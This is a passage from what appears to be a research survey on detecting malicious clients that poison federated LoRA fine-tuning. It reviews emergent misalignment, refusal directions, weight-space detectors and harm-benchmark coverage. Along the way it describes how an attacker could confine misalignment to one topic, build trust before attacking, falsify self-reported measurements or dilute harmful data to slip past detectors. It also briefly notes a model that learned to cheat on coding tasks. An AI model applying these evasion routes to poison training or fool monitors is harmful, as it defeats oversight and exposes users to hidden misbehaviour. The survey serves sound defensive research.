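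Training a model on general harmful data also misaligns it on specific topics. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model on 300 general harmful requests with compliant answers. It then complied with 92% to 98% of malicious-code requests on three benchmarks, more than after training on either of two datasets of harmful code. A client that trains on a broad mix of harmful material is therefore fairly easy to catch with tests on almost any kind of harm, but a client whose bad data covers only one subject is difficult to catch.

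### Damage that stays on its topic

Narrow misalignment seems harder to train than general misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the parameters and gives a more stable result. This makes sense, since a narrow change has to include both the bad behaviour and a boundary around it, and a dataset of only bad medical advice has no examples that show where that boundary is.

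One way to supply the boundary is to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Soligo and colleagues did this with a penalty on the KL divergence. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues tested, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the original and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also tried simply mixing in ordinary chat examples, equal to 5% of the bad data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage to questions in the area of the bad data.

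| Area of the bad data | Bad data only | With KL penalty | With 5% ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.6 / 51.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.4 / 52.0 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 17.2 |

The penalty reduced misalignment on every topic, including that of the bad data. The ordinary chat examples removed 78% to 95% of the general misalignment but barely changed the bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues wanted this result, because they were looking for a safeguard that still lets customers train unusual behaviour. It is a problem for a server that relies on off-topic tests, because a small amount of harmless data removed most of the misalignment those tests could detect.

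An attacker can better confine the misalignment to one topic by directly training the model to behave well on the others. When Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals on the other topics, along with some harmless examples, Mistral still refused only 27.7% of the general safety prompts, but it refused 99% of the cybersecurity prompts, 96% of the bias prompts and 97.5% of the toxicity prompts. Qwen recovered only partly, refusing 75% of the cybersecurity prompts and 85% of both the toxicity and bias prompts. Al Mamun and colleagues' examples about similar groups served the same purpose. The attacker may need to keep including such examples, because Soligo and colleagues found that a little training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread again. In a federation, though, the attacker can include them in every round it joins.

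A model can also show misalignment only when the prompt meets a certain condition. Betley and colleagues came across one case in a model trained on sequences of "evil" numbers, and Dubiński and colleagues looked for more. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But it sometimes gave misaligned answers when the questions mentioned the sea. It did so 8.7% of the time for a user bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time for one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry.

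GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. It was still 22.3% with that instruction when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Models trained on the educational version of the data passed the original tests but failed when the prompts resembled their training data. A clean result on the standard questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves near the topic of its bad data.

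### Shared directions and separate ones

Training on code can change a model's answers about Nazis, possibly because many topics depend on the same internal signals. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for directions in these numbers that correspond to some behaviour, then strengthen or remove a direction to see what changes.

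*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports such a direction for refusal. It is the difference between the average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. If $\hat r$ is that direction scaled to length 1 and $x$ is an activation, removing the direction gives

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Doing this at every layer largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

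Wang and colleagues found something similar for emergent misalignment. They split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million simpler features and looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", also responds to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that bad advice in one area is easier to produce in the voice of a bad character, so the model also picks up that character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature led to misaligned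 answers up to 62% of the time.

Other work shows that these signals are only partly shared. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on hate speech. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Yet strengthening any one direction raised refusals generally. Removing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced refusals on the other safety topics too, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This suggests that refusals on hate speech and on help with crime are lost together, at least when the intervention is this blunt.

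Finer interventions can partly separate kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined two kinds in Gemma-2-9B-IT and reports that switching off the features aligned with one kind mainly reduced refusals of that kind. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared seven harm categories, including one for hate and violence, and found that some features were shared across categories even after an effort to isolate each one.

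Refusal can be thought of as two steps, recognising that a request is harmful and then declining it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports this view, reporting a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama2. Tian and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning mainly damages the second step. Even in models that complied with over 96% of harmful requests, simple classifiers could still use the activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

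These accounts predict different results for off-topic tests:

- If training weakens the shared refusal step, or strengthens a persona that is active everywhere, failure rates should rise on many topics at once. A test on fraud would then reveal an attack on hate speech.
- If training breaks only the link between recognising hate speech and declining it, fraud and weapons should look normal. Closely related topics, such as harassment, might still move.
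- If training ties a bad persona to the topic, ordinary questions should look normal, but unrelated questions that mention the targeted group might not. The fishing-trip result fits this prediction.

Mushtaq and colleagues offer some evidence on which topics become misaligned together. Before any training, Mistral's internal direction for cybersecurity was most similar to its activations on safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with every other topic. The damage after training followed these similarities. But only two topics were targeted, so this could be a coincidence.

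### What averaging might do to the side effects

None of these experiments merged adapters from separate clients, so applying their results to federated training is an inference. Honest clients' data would probably act much like the ordinary chat that Kaczér and colleagues mixed in. Such data trains the model to behave well on general subjects but does little about a topic that only the saboteur's data covers. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been misaligned by insecure code and trained it on good health advice for 35 steps, which cut its general misalignment to 0.5%. It was still more likely to write insecure code than a model repaired with secure code.

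Suppose the saboteur's training, if unopposed, would raise the failure rate from 4% to 60% on hate speech and from 4% to 10% on fraud. On hate speech, where honest training undoes only 1% of the change per round, the balance calculation from the previous section has the model settling about 85% of the way to the saboteur's target, with a failure rate of about 51%. On fraud, if each of the nine honest clients counteracts the change as strongly as the saboteur drives it, the model settles 10% of the way there, with a failure rate of 4.6%.

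A server would struggle to notice that rise of 0.6 points. With 500 fraud prompts for each version of the model, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap) is about 1.3 points. The server would need roughly 9,000 prompts per version for the rise to be twice the standard error.

If the server can see each client's adapter, testing the adapters before merging would work better. After a round of local training that closes half the remaining gap, the saboteur's own copy would be 55% of the way to its target and fail 7.3% of the fraud prompts. With 500 prompts, that is a little more than two standard errors above 4%. But when the server tests ten clients, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one round in ten.

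These numbers depend on invented rates and on the assumption that failures rise in proportion to the change in the model. Some evidence also goes against the inference. Al Mamun and colleagues saw more off-target refusals in their federated experiment than in central training, so averaging doesn't always shrink side effects. However, their attack induced refusals rather than harmful answers.

Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety more on some topics than on others. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found this in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning among the worst affected categories. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports more harmful answers in all eleven categories tested after tuning on reasoning or medical tasks, and fraud again had one of the largest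 increases. A small rise in fraud failures might therefore occur even if every client is honest.

Internal signals may be more sensitive to misalignment than answers are. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that model also scored 0%. The server has the merged model's weights, so it could monitor such a feature without any data on the corrupted topic, but this would detect the attack only if the attack involves that persona.

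### What an off-topic alarm can tell the server

If failures on fraud rise sharply, something in recent training has damaged the model. That training needn't have been about fraud, and the topic that got worst can easily be different from the one the training was about. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed Qwen's refusals on general safety, its refusals on cybersecurity fell even further, from 93% to 5%. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, training on bad legal and security advice led to misaligned answers more often on general questions than on legal and security ones, partly because many of the answers in those two areas were incoherent and so didn't count.

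Some questions also draw misaligned answers more easily than others, whatever the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a modest correlation between a model's scores after narrow training and the scores of its base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions from the model's activations before the narrow training. A misaligned answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of where the bad data came from.

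The pattern of misalignment across several topics might be more informative. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave advice that would harm the user. To infer the cause from such a pattern, a server would need examples of the patterns that known attacks produce, and it would have none for a topic nobody had thought to include.

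## Can a detector trained on known attacks recognise one on a new topic?

A server can make its own examples of some attacks by simulating clients and training some of them on harmful answers. It can then train a detector to distinguish their updates from honest ones. The detector takes only an adapter's weights as input, so the server needs no prompts to run it. It will work on a topic it wasn't trained on only if, for example, an update that teaches hate speech looks like one that teaches fraud. The closest test so far suggests that such updates have something in common, but the malicious clients in that test did not try to evade detection.

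### How the detector works

Tao and colleagues built a detector of this kind, Safe-FedLLM, for LoRA adapters. They prepare it before federated training begins:

1. They simulate clients' local training with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps that the real clients will use. Half of the simulated clients are malicious.
2. After each local step $t$, they record how far the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer have moved from their starting values, $B_t - B_0$.
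3. They string these differences together into one long vector $x$ and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
4. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each update a probability of being malicious:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(a^\top \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} + c\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $c$ are the values the regression learns. An update counts as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8.

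A detector trained on known attacks can work where Krum and similar rules fail. In the earlier example with ten clients, Krum chose the corrupted update because the change on hate speech was smaller than the ordinary differences between honest clients. If the detector has learned the direction of the hate-speech change from labelled examples, it can measure every update along that direction alone. The saboteur then scores 0.5 and the honest clients score 0, however much they differ in other ways.

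The server uses the scores to lower the weight of suspect clients, and Tao and colleagues tested three ways of doing so. The step variant scores the client's adapter after each of its ten local steps and sets the weight to the share of benign verdicts, with older rounds counting for less. The client variant scores only the final update and averages the result over the rounds that the client has joined. In the shadow variant, each client also trains a second adapter, which the server uses for detection and never merges. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps on this adapter look malicious, the server multiplies the client's usual weight by

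$$w = (1-\rho)^7$$

One suspicious step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and three in ten cut it to 0.08. In all three variants, the server skips the round if the average of these factors falls below 0.2.

### Results on familiar data

The test used the same setup as Ye and colleagues' experiment, with three malicious clients out of ten and 100 rounds of training. The table shows the percentage of safe answers when the honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and the malicious ones on BeaverTails.

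| Aggregation rule | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal phrases | Llama-3.1-8B, MD-Judge | Qwen2.5-7B, refusal phrases | Qwen2.5-7B, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 90.77 | 75.77 | 97.69 | 96.15 |
| Plain average | 51.73 | 14.81 | 60.77 | 44.23 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 20.58 | 72.88 | 59.04 |
| DnC | 60.00 | 16.92 | 80.58 | 67.12 |
| Step variant | 88.85 | 76.35 | 70.38 | 58.46 |
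| Client variant | 84.42 | 65.96 | 69.04 | 56.73 |
| Shadow variant | 91.92 | 77.12 | 97.88 | 96.92 |

The shadow variant restored both models to about the level they had without an attack. On Llama, it labelled every update correctly for all four pairs of datasets. The step and client variants were less reliable. On Qwen, they did worse than Multi-Krum and DnC on this pair, although they beat both on the other three.

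These figures don't show whether the detector works on a new topic. Tao and colleagues trained it on different examples from the ones their clients used, but both sets came from the same four datasets, so the figures only measure how well it detects new examples of attacks it was trained on.

### A topic left out of training

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Safe-FCL*. They sorted 49,765 question-and-answer pairs into five kinds of harm and trained their detector on four of them in turn: physical and public safety, privacy, deception about property and identity, and digital security. They then stopped training it and applied it to the fifth, "discrimination and interpersonal harm", which is close to the hate speech in the running example. They used Llama-3.1-8B, with the same numbers of clients, malicious clients and rounds per topic as in Tao and colleagues' test.

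A detector that learns topics in turn can forget the earlier ones. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues find the directions in each detector layer's inputs that mattered for earlier topics. They then remove the part of any later change that would affect the response to those inputs:

$$W^{+} = W + D - (DU)U^\top$$

$W$ is the layer's weights before the change, $D$ is the change the optimiser proposes, and the columns of $U$ are the protected directions. An input along a protected direction produces the same output before and after.

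The table gives the percentage of updates on the fifth topic that each detector classified correctly. For the second column, the detectors learned the same four topics in a different order, starting with digital security.

| Detector | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-FCL | 96.60 | 95.87 |
| Safe-FCL without the protection | 96.30 | 89.93 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client variant | 91.67 | 88.33 |
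| Safe-FedLLM, step variant | 90.33 | 93.00 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow variant | 77.17 | 94.40 |

Most of these detectors did well on a topic they weren't trained on, so harmful updates on different topics must have something in common that a classifier can use. The ranking of the detectors is less informative, because changing only the order of the training topics changed the shadow variant's score by 17 points. Both orders also leave out the same topic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detectors would do on another new topic, such as privacy.

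The 96.60% accuracy is also hard to interpret, because Ma and colleagues don't give the number of updates they tested or the share that were malicious. If the share was 30%, as in their federation, a detector that flagged no updates would be right 70% of the time. An error rate of 3.4% could then mean that the detector missed about one malicious update in nine, or flagged about one honest update in twenty.

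Another of their results suggests that part of what a detector learns is specific to a topic. In the second order, the shadow variant was trained on digital security and then on privacy, after which its accuracy on digital security dropped by 28.8 points. If malicious updates looked the same on every topic, training on privacy should have barely reduced that accuracy.

More accurate detection made only a small difference to the merged model. After further federated training on the fifth topic, 95.57% of its answers were safe by the refusal-phrase score and 96.97% by MD-Judge. The best rival method was 2.33 points behind on the refusal-phrase score and 0.47 points behind on MD-Judge.

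### What malicious updates have in common

A small calculation shows when a detector should carry over to a new topic. Suppose that an attack on topic $i$ changes the adapter by $g + k_i$, where $g$ is the same for every topic and $k_i$ is specific to one. Assume that all these parts are at right angles to each other and to the honest clients' changes. Suppose too that the detector scores each update along the average direction of the attacks it has learned. After $m$ topics, the scores are

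$$\text{known topic: } \lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert k\rVert^2}{m}, \qquad \text{new topic: } \lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad \text{honest client: } 0$$

If $g$ has length 0.4 and each $k_i$ has length 0.3, the whole change has length 0.5, as in the earlier examples. A detector trained on one topic scores a known attack 0.25 and a new one 0.16. A detector trained on four topics scores them 0.18 and 0.16, so a threshold set for known attacks is much more likely to catch the new one. If $g$ is close to zero, the new attack scores about the same as honest behaviour, however many topics the detector was trained on.

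In Ma and colleagues' experiment, $g$ may well represent answering harmful requests instead of declining them. The honest clients' data included harmful requests with safe answers, so a detector could not identify attackers by dangerous subject matter alone. This is encouraging for the running example, where the saboteur teaches the model to answer harmful requests.

However, $g$ might also represent a style of writing or the source of the text. All five topics came from the same pool of 34 datasets, and about a third of the examples came from one family, PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the harmless material came from different places, such as Stack Exchange and a set of questions about privacy policies. A detector could therefore partly succeed by recognising where a client's examples came from. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem in classifiers that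 use a model's activations to spot malicious prompts. These classifiers had learned patterns of instruction and trigger words instead of harmfulness, and simple counts of word sequences did about as well. A fairer test of Safe-FCL would take the fifth topic from datasets that supplied none of the other four.

The test also differed from the running example in that all its honest clients were training on the new topic, along with the malicious ones. In the running example, the other nine clients work on letters, code and contracts, and some of that work may be as unfamiliar to the detector as hate speech is. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how often their detector would flag honest clients that do specialised work.

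### Other kinds of attack

Neither group tested attacks that make a model refuse harmless questions. If teaching a model to refuse is roughly the opposite of teaching it to comply, the update from such an attack would be $-g + k$. It would score $-0.16$ in the calculation above, so the detector would rate it safer than an honest client's update. The real directions may not be so neatly opposed, but there is no clear reason to expect a detector trained only on harmful compliance to catch induced refusals, or subtly wrong legal or medical advice, which looks much like ordinary helpful text.

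*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and trained a classifier to separate healthy ones from ones trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. The classifier made no mistakes on 11 test adapters. Paul then tested it on adapters made without training, by writing a direction for weaker refusal straight into the matrices. It rated every one of these healthier than every adapter of the harmful kind it had been trained to detect. This shows that a detector can be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar change, although the example is a weak model of a real attack because the new adapters could no longer produce coherent text.

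There is more evidence on backdoors, where a planted trigger sets off the bad behaviour. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained detectors on adapters with one type of backdoor and tested them on three others. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own detector scored at least 0.998 on the type it was trained on and between 0.601 and 0.996 on new types. An older detector, PEFTGuard, scored between 0.662 and 0.986 on new types. A simpler one, based on *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), stayed close to 0.5 throughout. The original evaluation of that method used new adapters but the same types of attack as in training.

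A detector can also rank new attacks correctly and still misclassify them. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports poor accuracy on unknown attacks even though the AUROC showed some ability to separate them. The threshold that suited the known attacks was probably wrong for the new ones. Training on three types of attack and averaging several classifiers improved the results on a fourth, but a server with no examples of the new attack can't check whether its threshold is right.

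Sometimes a server knows the topic but is not allowed to hold examples of it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) deals with image models and illegal images of children. It trains a detector only on harmless adapters, including some that differ in the age of the people they depict, and uses it to screen uploads. This method could help when the server knows the topic and lacks only the data, but not when nobody has thought of the topic, because somebody has to choose harmless adapters to stand in for the harmful ones.

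### When the detector goes out of date

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their detector works only if clients start from the same random adapter as in the simulation. The reason is that $B$ starts at zero, so the first step of plain gradient descent changes it by a product that contains the random $A$:

$$\Delta B = -\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The same training data gives the same $G$, but a different random $A$ turns it into a different $\Delta B$. The detector would then be looking in the wrong direction.

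In the plain protocol the server hands out the first adapter, so it can meet this condition. But $A$ and the rest of the merged adapter change during training, which is probably one reason the step and client variants became less precise in later rounds. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's security factor after round 20. They also warn that the detector may fail on a different base model, in which case the server would have to retrain it.

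If the server holds the factors fixed, an attacker can train on ordinary data for 20 rounds, earn a good factor, and then use the other 80 rounds to teach the model to write hate speech. The shadow variant avoids this by keeping its second adapter separate from the merged model, which limits the drift and lets the server keep updating the factors.

### Measurements that the client makes itself

The shadow variant has a different weakness because the client trains the second adapter itself. A malicious client could train it on harmless chats and send the server a corrupted main adapter. The server can't repeat the measurement, because that would require the client's private examples. Tao and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Their malicious clients trained both adapters on the same harmful data, so the perfect detection rates apply to attackers who don't falsify the second adapter.

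Safe-FCL has the same gap. It calculates a client's safety score $s_i$ from a separate run over the client's own examples, not from the update that the server merges. It does have a second check, which measures how far each part of the real update departs from past behaviour. It then multiplies the weight of that part by

$$\exp\!\big[-\lambda\,(1-s_i)\,D_{i,m}\big]$$

where $D_{i,m}$ is the departure for client $i$ in part $m$ of the model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A client that fakes a perfect run has $s_i = 1$. The exponent is then zero and the multiplier is 1, however strange the real update is. The first check therefore switches off the second one for exactly the client that cheats. Ma and colleagues say that they have not explored attackers who adapt to the defence.

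Of these methods, only the client variant of Safe-FedLLM relies entirely on the update that the server merges. The step variant needs the adapter's intermediate states, which clients don't normally send. The client variant's results are therefore the fairest guide to protection against a dishonest client. They were good on Llama and mixed on Qwen.

A malicious client could also mix harmful examples with ordinary ones, so that fewer of its steps look suspicious. If two steps in ten look suspicious, the shadow variant multiplies the client's weight by $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$, which reduces its share among ten clients from 0.1 to about 0.023. In the earlier calculation where no honest client has data on the topic, the model would still move 68% of the way to the malicious client's target in 100 rounds. Mixing would make the malicious client's training less effective, so 68% is probably an overestimate.

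A careless client wouldn't adapt to the detector or falsify a measurement. But its harmful examples would probably be scattered among harmless ones, as in the gaming forum's old logs, so it might get the same mild penalty.

### Screening without examples of attacks

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not need known attacks. Its server examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the model. It stores each client's latest change to these layers and measures how far each current client's change is from the median of the stored changes. The server then uses a statistical test to decide whether the clients form one group or two. If there are two, it drops the group farther from the median.

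With 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, this method beat six others on three kinds of model. On one of them, perplexity was 1,282 with this method and 1,450 with the best rival. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. But the attack was crude, because the malicious clients replaced every word the model should have predicted with a random one, which damages its language in general. The researchers also trained the models from scratch, and all of them had a perplexity above 200 even with the defence, so they were far less capable than a working chatbot.

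The method would be hard to apply to the running example. Clients that train only a LoRA adapter usually leave the normalisation layers frozen, so there would be no changes to compare. The method also assumes that malicious clients are a minority and don't imitate honest ones. Most importantly, it again assumes that malicious updates lie farther from the centre than honest ones, and Al Mamun and colleagues found the opposite for induced refusals.

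### From a suspect client to a topic

All of these detectors classify clients or adapters, not topics. Even a detector with a separate label for each topic could only assign an attack on a new topic to one of the topics it had learned, so it might label hate speech as fraud.

The detector will also flag some honest clients. In Tao and colleagues' test on Llama with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the client variant caught every malicious update but flagged 7.5% of honest ones. At those rates, a server with one malicious client in ten would flag about 17 of every 100 updates, seven of them honest.

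A flag is still useful because it identifies which adapter to test before merging. In the earlier fraud example, testing all ten adapters gave about a one in ten chance of a false alarm each round. Testing only the flagged one lowers that to about one in a hundred. But the test requires prompts that reveal the damage, and if nobody anticipated hate speech, the server has no such prompts for it.

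## How much can a broad set of harm probes cover?

Governments, companies and researchers have published long lists of the harms a language model can do, many of them with test prompts. By running all these prompts, a server can test for harms that its own staff may not have thought of. This would be enough in the running example, because the best-known lists include hate speech and a model that writes it 60% of the time would almost certainly fail at least one of ten prompts. The method is much weaker when the corrupted topic is a single ethnic group, a harmless subject or a harm that no list contains.

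### Comparing two models topic by topic

The procedure is simple:

1. The server chooses a list of harm categories.
2. It collects or writes several prompts for each category.
3. It gives the same prompts to the reference model and the merged model.
4. A judge model labels every answer.
5. For each topic, the server subtracts the reference model's failure rate from the merged model's and looks for large increases.

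The subtraction matters because clean models fail much more often on some topics than on others. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on a wide range of risky requests. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of them overall, but the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. A server that flagged every topic with a failure rate above, say, 10% would flag regulated advice in every round, whether or not a client had tampered with the model.

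Zeng and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two newest refused fewer than 10% of requests about the military and warfare, a lower rate than the older versions. Comparing two versions of a model topic by topic can therefore reveal a narrow change, although this change matched OpenAI's policy, which no longer listed the topic.

Subtraction also removes some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose that the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is $v$, the server measures

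$$\hat v = f + (s-f)\,v$$

and the measured change between the two models is

$$\hat v' - \hat v_0 = (s-f)(v' - v_0)$$

False alarms mostly cancel out when the server measures a change in the rate of harm. With a detection rate of $s = 0.98$ and a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.14$, a true rise from 4% to 60% would appear as a rise from 17% to 64%, so the server would still measure 47 of the 56 percentage points.

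The benchmark in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a model's failure rate by that of a reference drawn from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues point out that their judge's bias affects both rates, so it distorts the grade less. But false alarms don't fully cancel in a ratio. In the example above, the true ratio is 15 and the measured ratio is less than 4.

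The cancellation also requires the judge to make the same mistakes on both models, which may not hold if fine-tuning changes the model's style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed. If nine clients train the model on formal letters and contracts, part of any measured change may come from how the judge scores formal writing. This would probably affect many topics at once, so the server should also check whether the score on one topic has changed much more than the scores on the rest.

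### What the lists contain

The lists differ in where their topics come from. Zeng and colleagues extracted theirs from government regulations and company policies. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merged ten earlier datasets and split their vague categories, such as "illegal activities", into narrower ones. A working group at the industry body MLCommons agreed on the hazards in AILuminate.

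| List | Topics | Source of the topics | Test prompts | Treatment of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314, grouped into 45 | 8 government frameworks, 16 company policies | 5,694 | One of the 45, divided by the characteristic under attack |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 10 earlier datasets | 440, plus 8,800 rewordings | Narrower topics, such as promoting social stereotypes |
| AILuminate v1.0 | 12 | Open working group | 24,000 | One of the 12 |

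Two lists can both include hate speech but define it differently. AILuminate counts an answer as hateful if it demeans people for their sensitive personal characteristics, but explicitly allows answers that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. AIR-Bench includes occupation among the targets of hate speech. If a saboteur taught the model to write abuse about lawyers, AIR-Bench could detect it, while a judge following AILuminate's definition of hate would pass the answers.

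Newer lists mostly build on older ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) sorts 32,460 samples from nine datasets into 15 categories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, has 15 categories and 55 subcategories. It takes its main structure from an earlier list that combined SALAD-Bench, several company policies and other taxonomies. SALAD-Bench itself merged eight earlier benchmarks.

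Zeng and colleagues measured how much some of these lists miss by comparing three benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories in their own list. SALAD-Bench covered 32 of them (71%), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51%) and HarmBench covered 12 (about 26%). At least eight categories were missing from all three, including automated decisions about people, non-consensual nudity and discrimination against protected groups.

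If the three benchmarks had missed categories independently of each other, the expected number missing from all three would be

$$45 \times \frac{13}{45} \times \frac{22}{45} \times \frac{33}{45} \approx 4.7$$

The actual number is nearly twice that, which suggests that the lists tend to have the same gaps. A fourth list of the same kind would therefore probably add less coverage than its length implies. The evidence is limited to three benchmarks and relies on Zeng and colleagues' own judgement of which categories match. The comparison also shows only what the other lists miss from AIR-Bench, and AIR-Bench would itself miss any harm that no regulation or company policy mentions.

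Merging the lists also takes judgement. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten labelling schemes that don't translate directly into one another, from an offensive-or-not label to a twelve-category hierarchy of hazards. Lists that share a topic may also give it very different amounts of attention. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of five benchmarks by meaning and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. In the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues merged, self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud.

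Another weakness of published prompts is that the saboteur can read them. It could train the model to refuse the hate-speech prompts in a public benchmark while still writing hate speech in response to other requests. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to pass. A server could similarly write its own prompts for each public category and keep them secret from clients.

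### How many prompts a topic needs

Suppose that a corrupted topic produces harmful answers 30% of the time and a clean topic 1% of the time. The server sends ten prompts on each topic and flags a topic if it sees at least one harmful answer. It will catch the corrupted topic with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

but it will also flag a clean topic with probability $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$, or about 10 clean topics in every 100. Requiring two harmful answers reduces the false flags to about 0.4 per 100 topics, but the probability of catching the corrupted one falls to 0.85. More prompts improve both numbers:

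| Prompts per topic | Harmful answers required | Chance of catching the corrupted topic | Clean topics flagged, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.1 |

SORRY-Bench has ten basic prompts per topic, and AIR-Bench has about 18 for each of its 314 risks, so both are large enough to detect a topic this badly corrupted. The server can also reduce the number of prompts from 2,000 to about 1,200 by testing in two stages. It could send ten prompts on each of 100 topics, then send 20 new prompts on every topic that produced a harmful answer and flag the topics that give at least three more harmful answers. This catches the corrupted topic with probability 0.94 and almost never flags a clean one.

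These figures assume that the prompts are independent, so that the model's failure on one doesn't change its chance of failing on the next. Prompts written to a template often aren't independent. If the ten prompts were two questions in five wordings each, and the model treated every wording of a question alike, the chance of seeing a harmful answer would be only $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. If the behaviour needs a trigger that none of the prompts contain, more prompts of the same kind won't reveal it.

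The calculation also depends on having prompts for the right topic. Without a list, the server could draw prompts at random from ordinary use. If the corrupted topic makes up one prompt in 1,000, each draw has a probability of $0.001 \times 0.3 = 0.0003$ of revealing the damage. For a 95% chance of at least one such answer, the server needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0003)} \approx 10{,}000$$

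prompts. This is a realistic share for hate speech. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, put hate and toxicity at 0.14% of requests in WildChat, the collection of real chats that Ye and colleagues used, which would require about 7,100 prompts.

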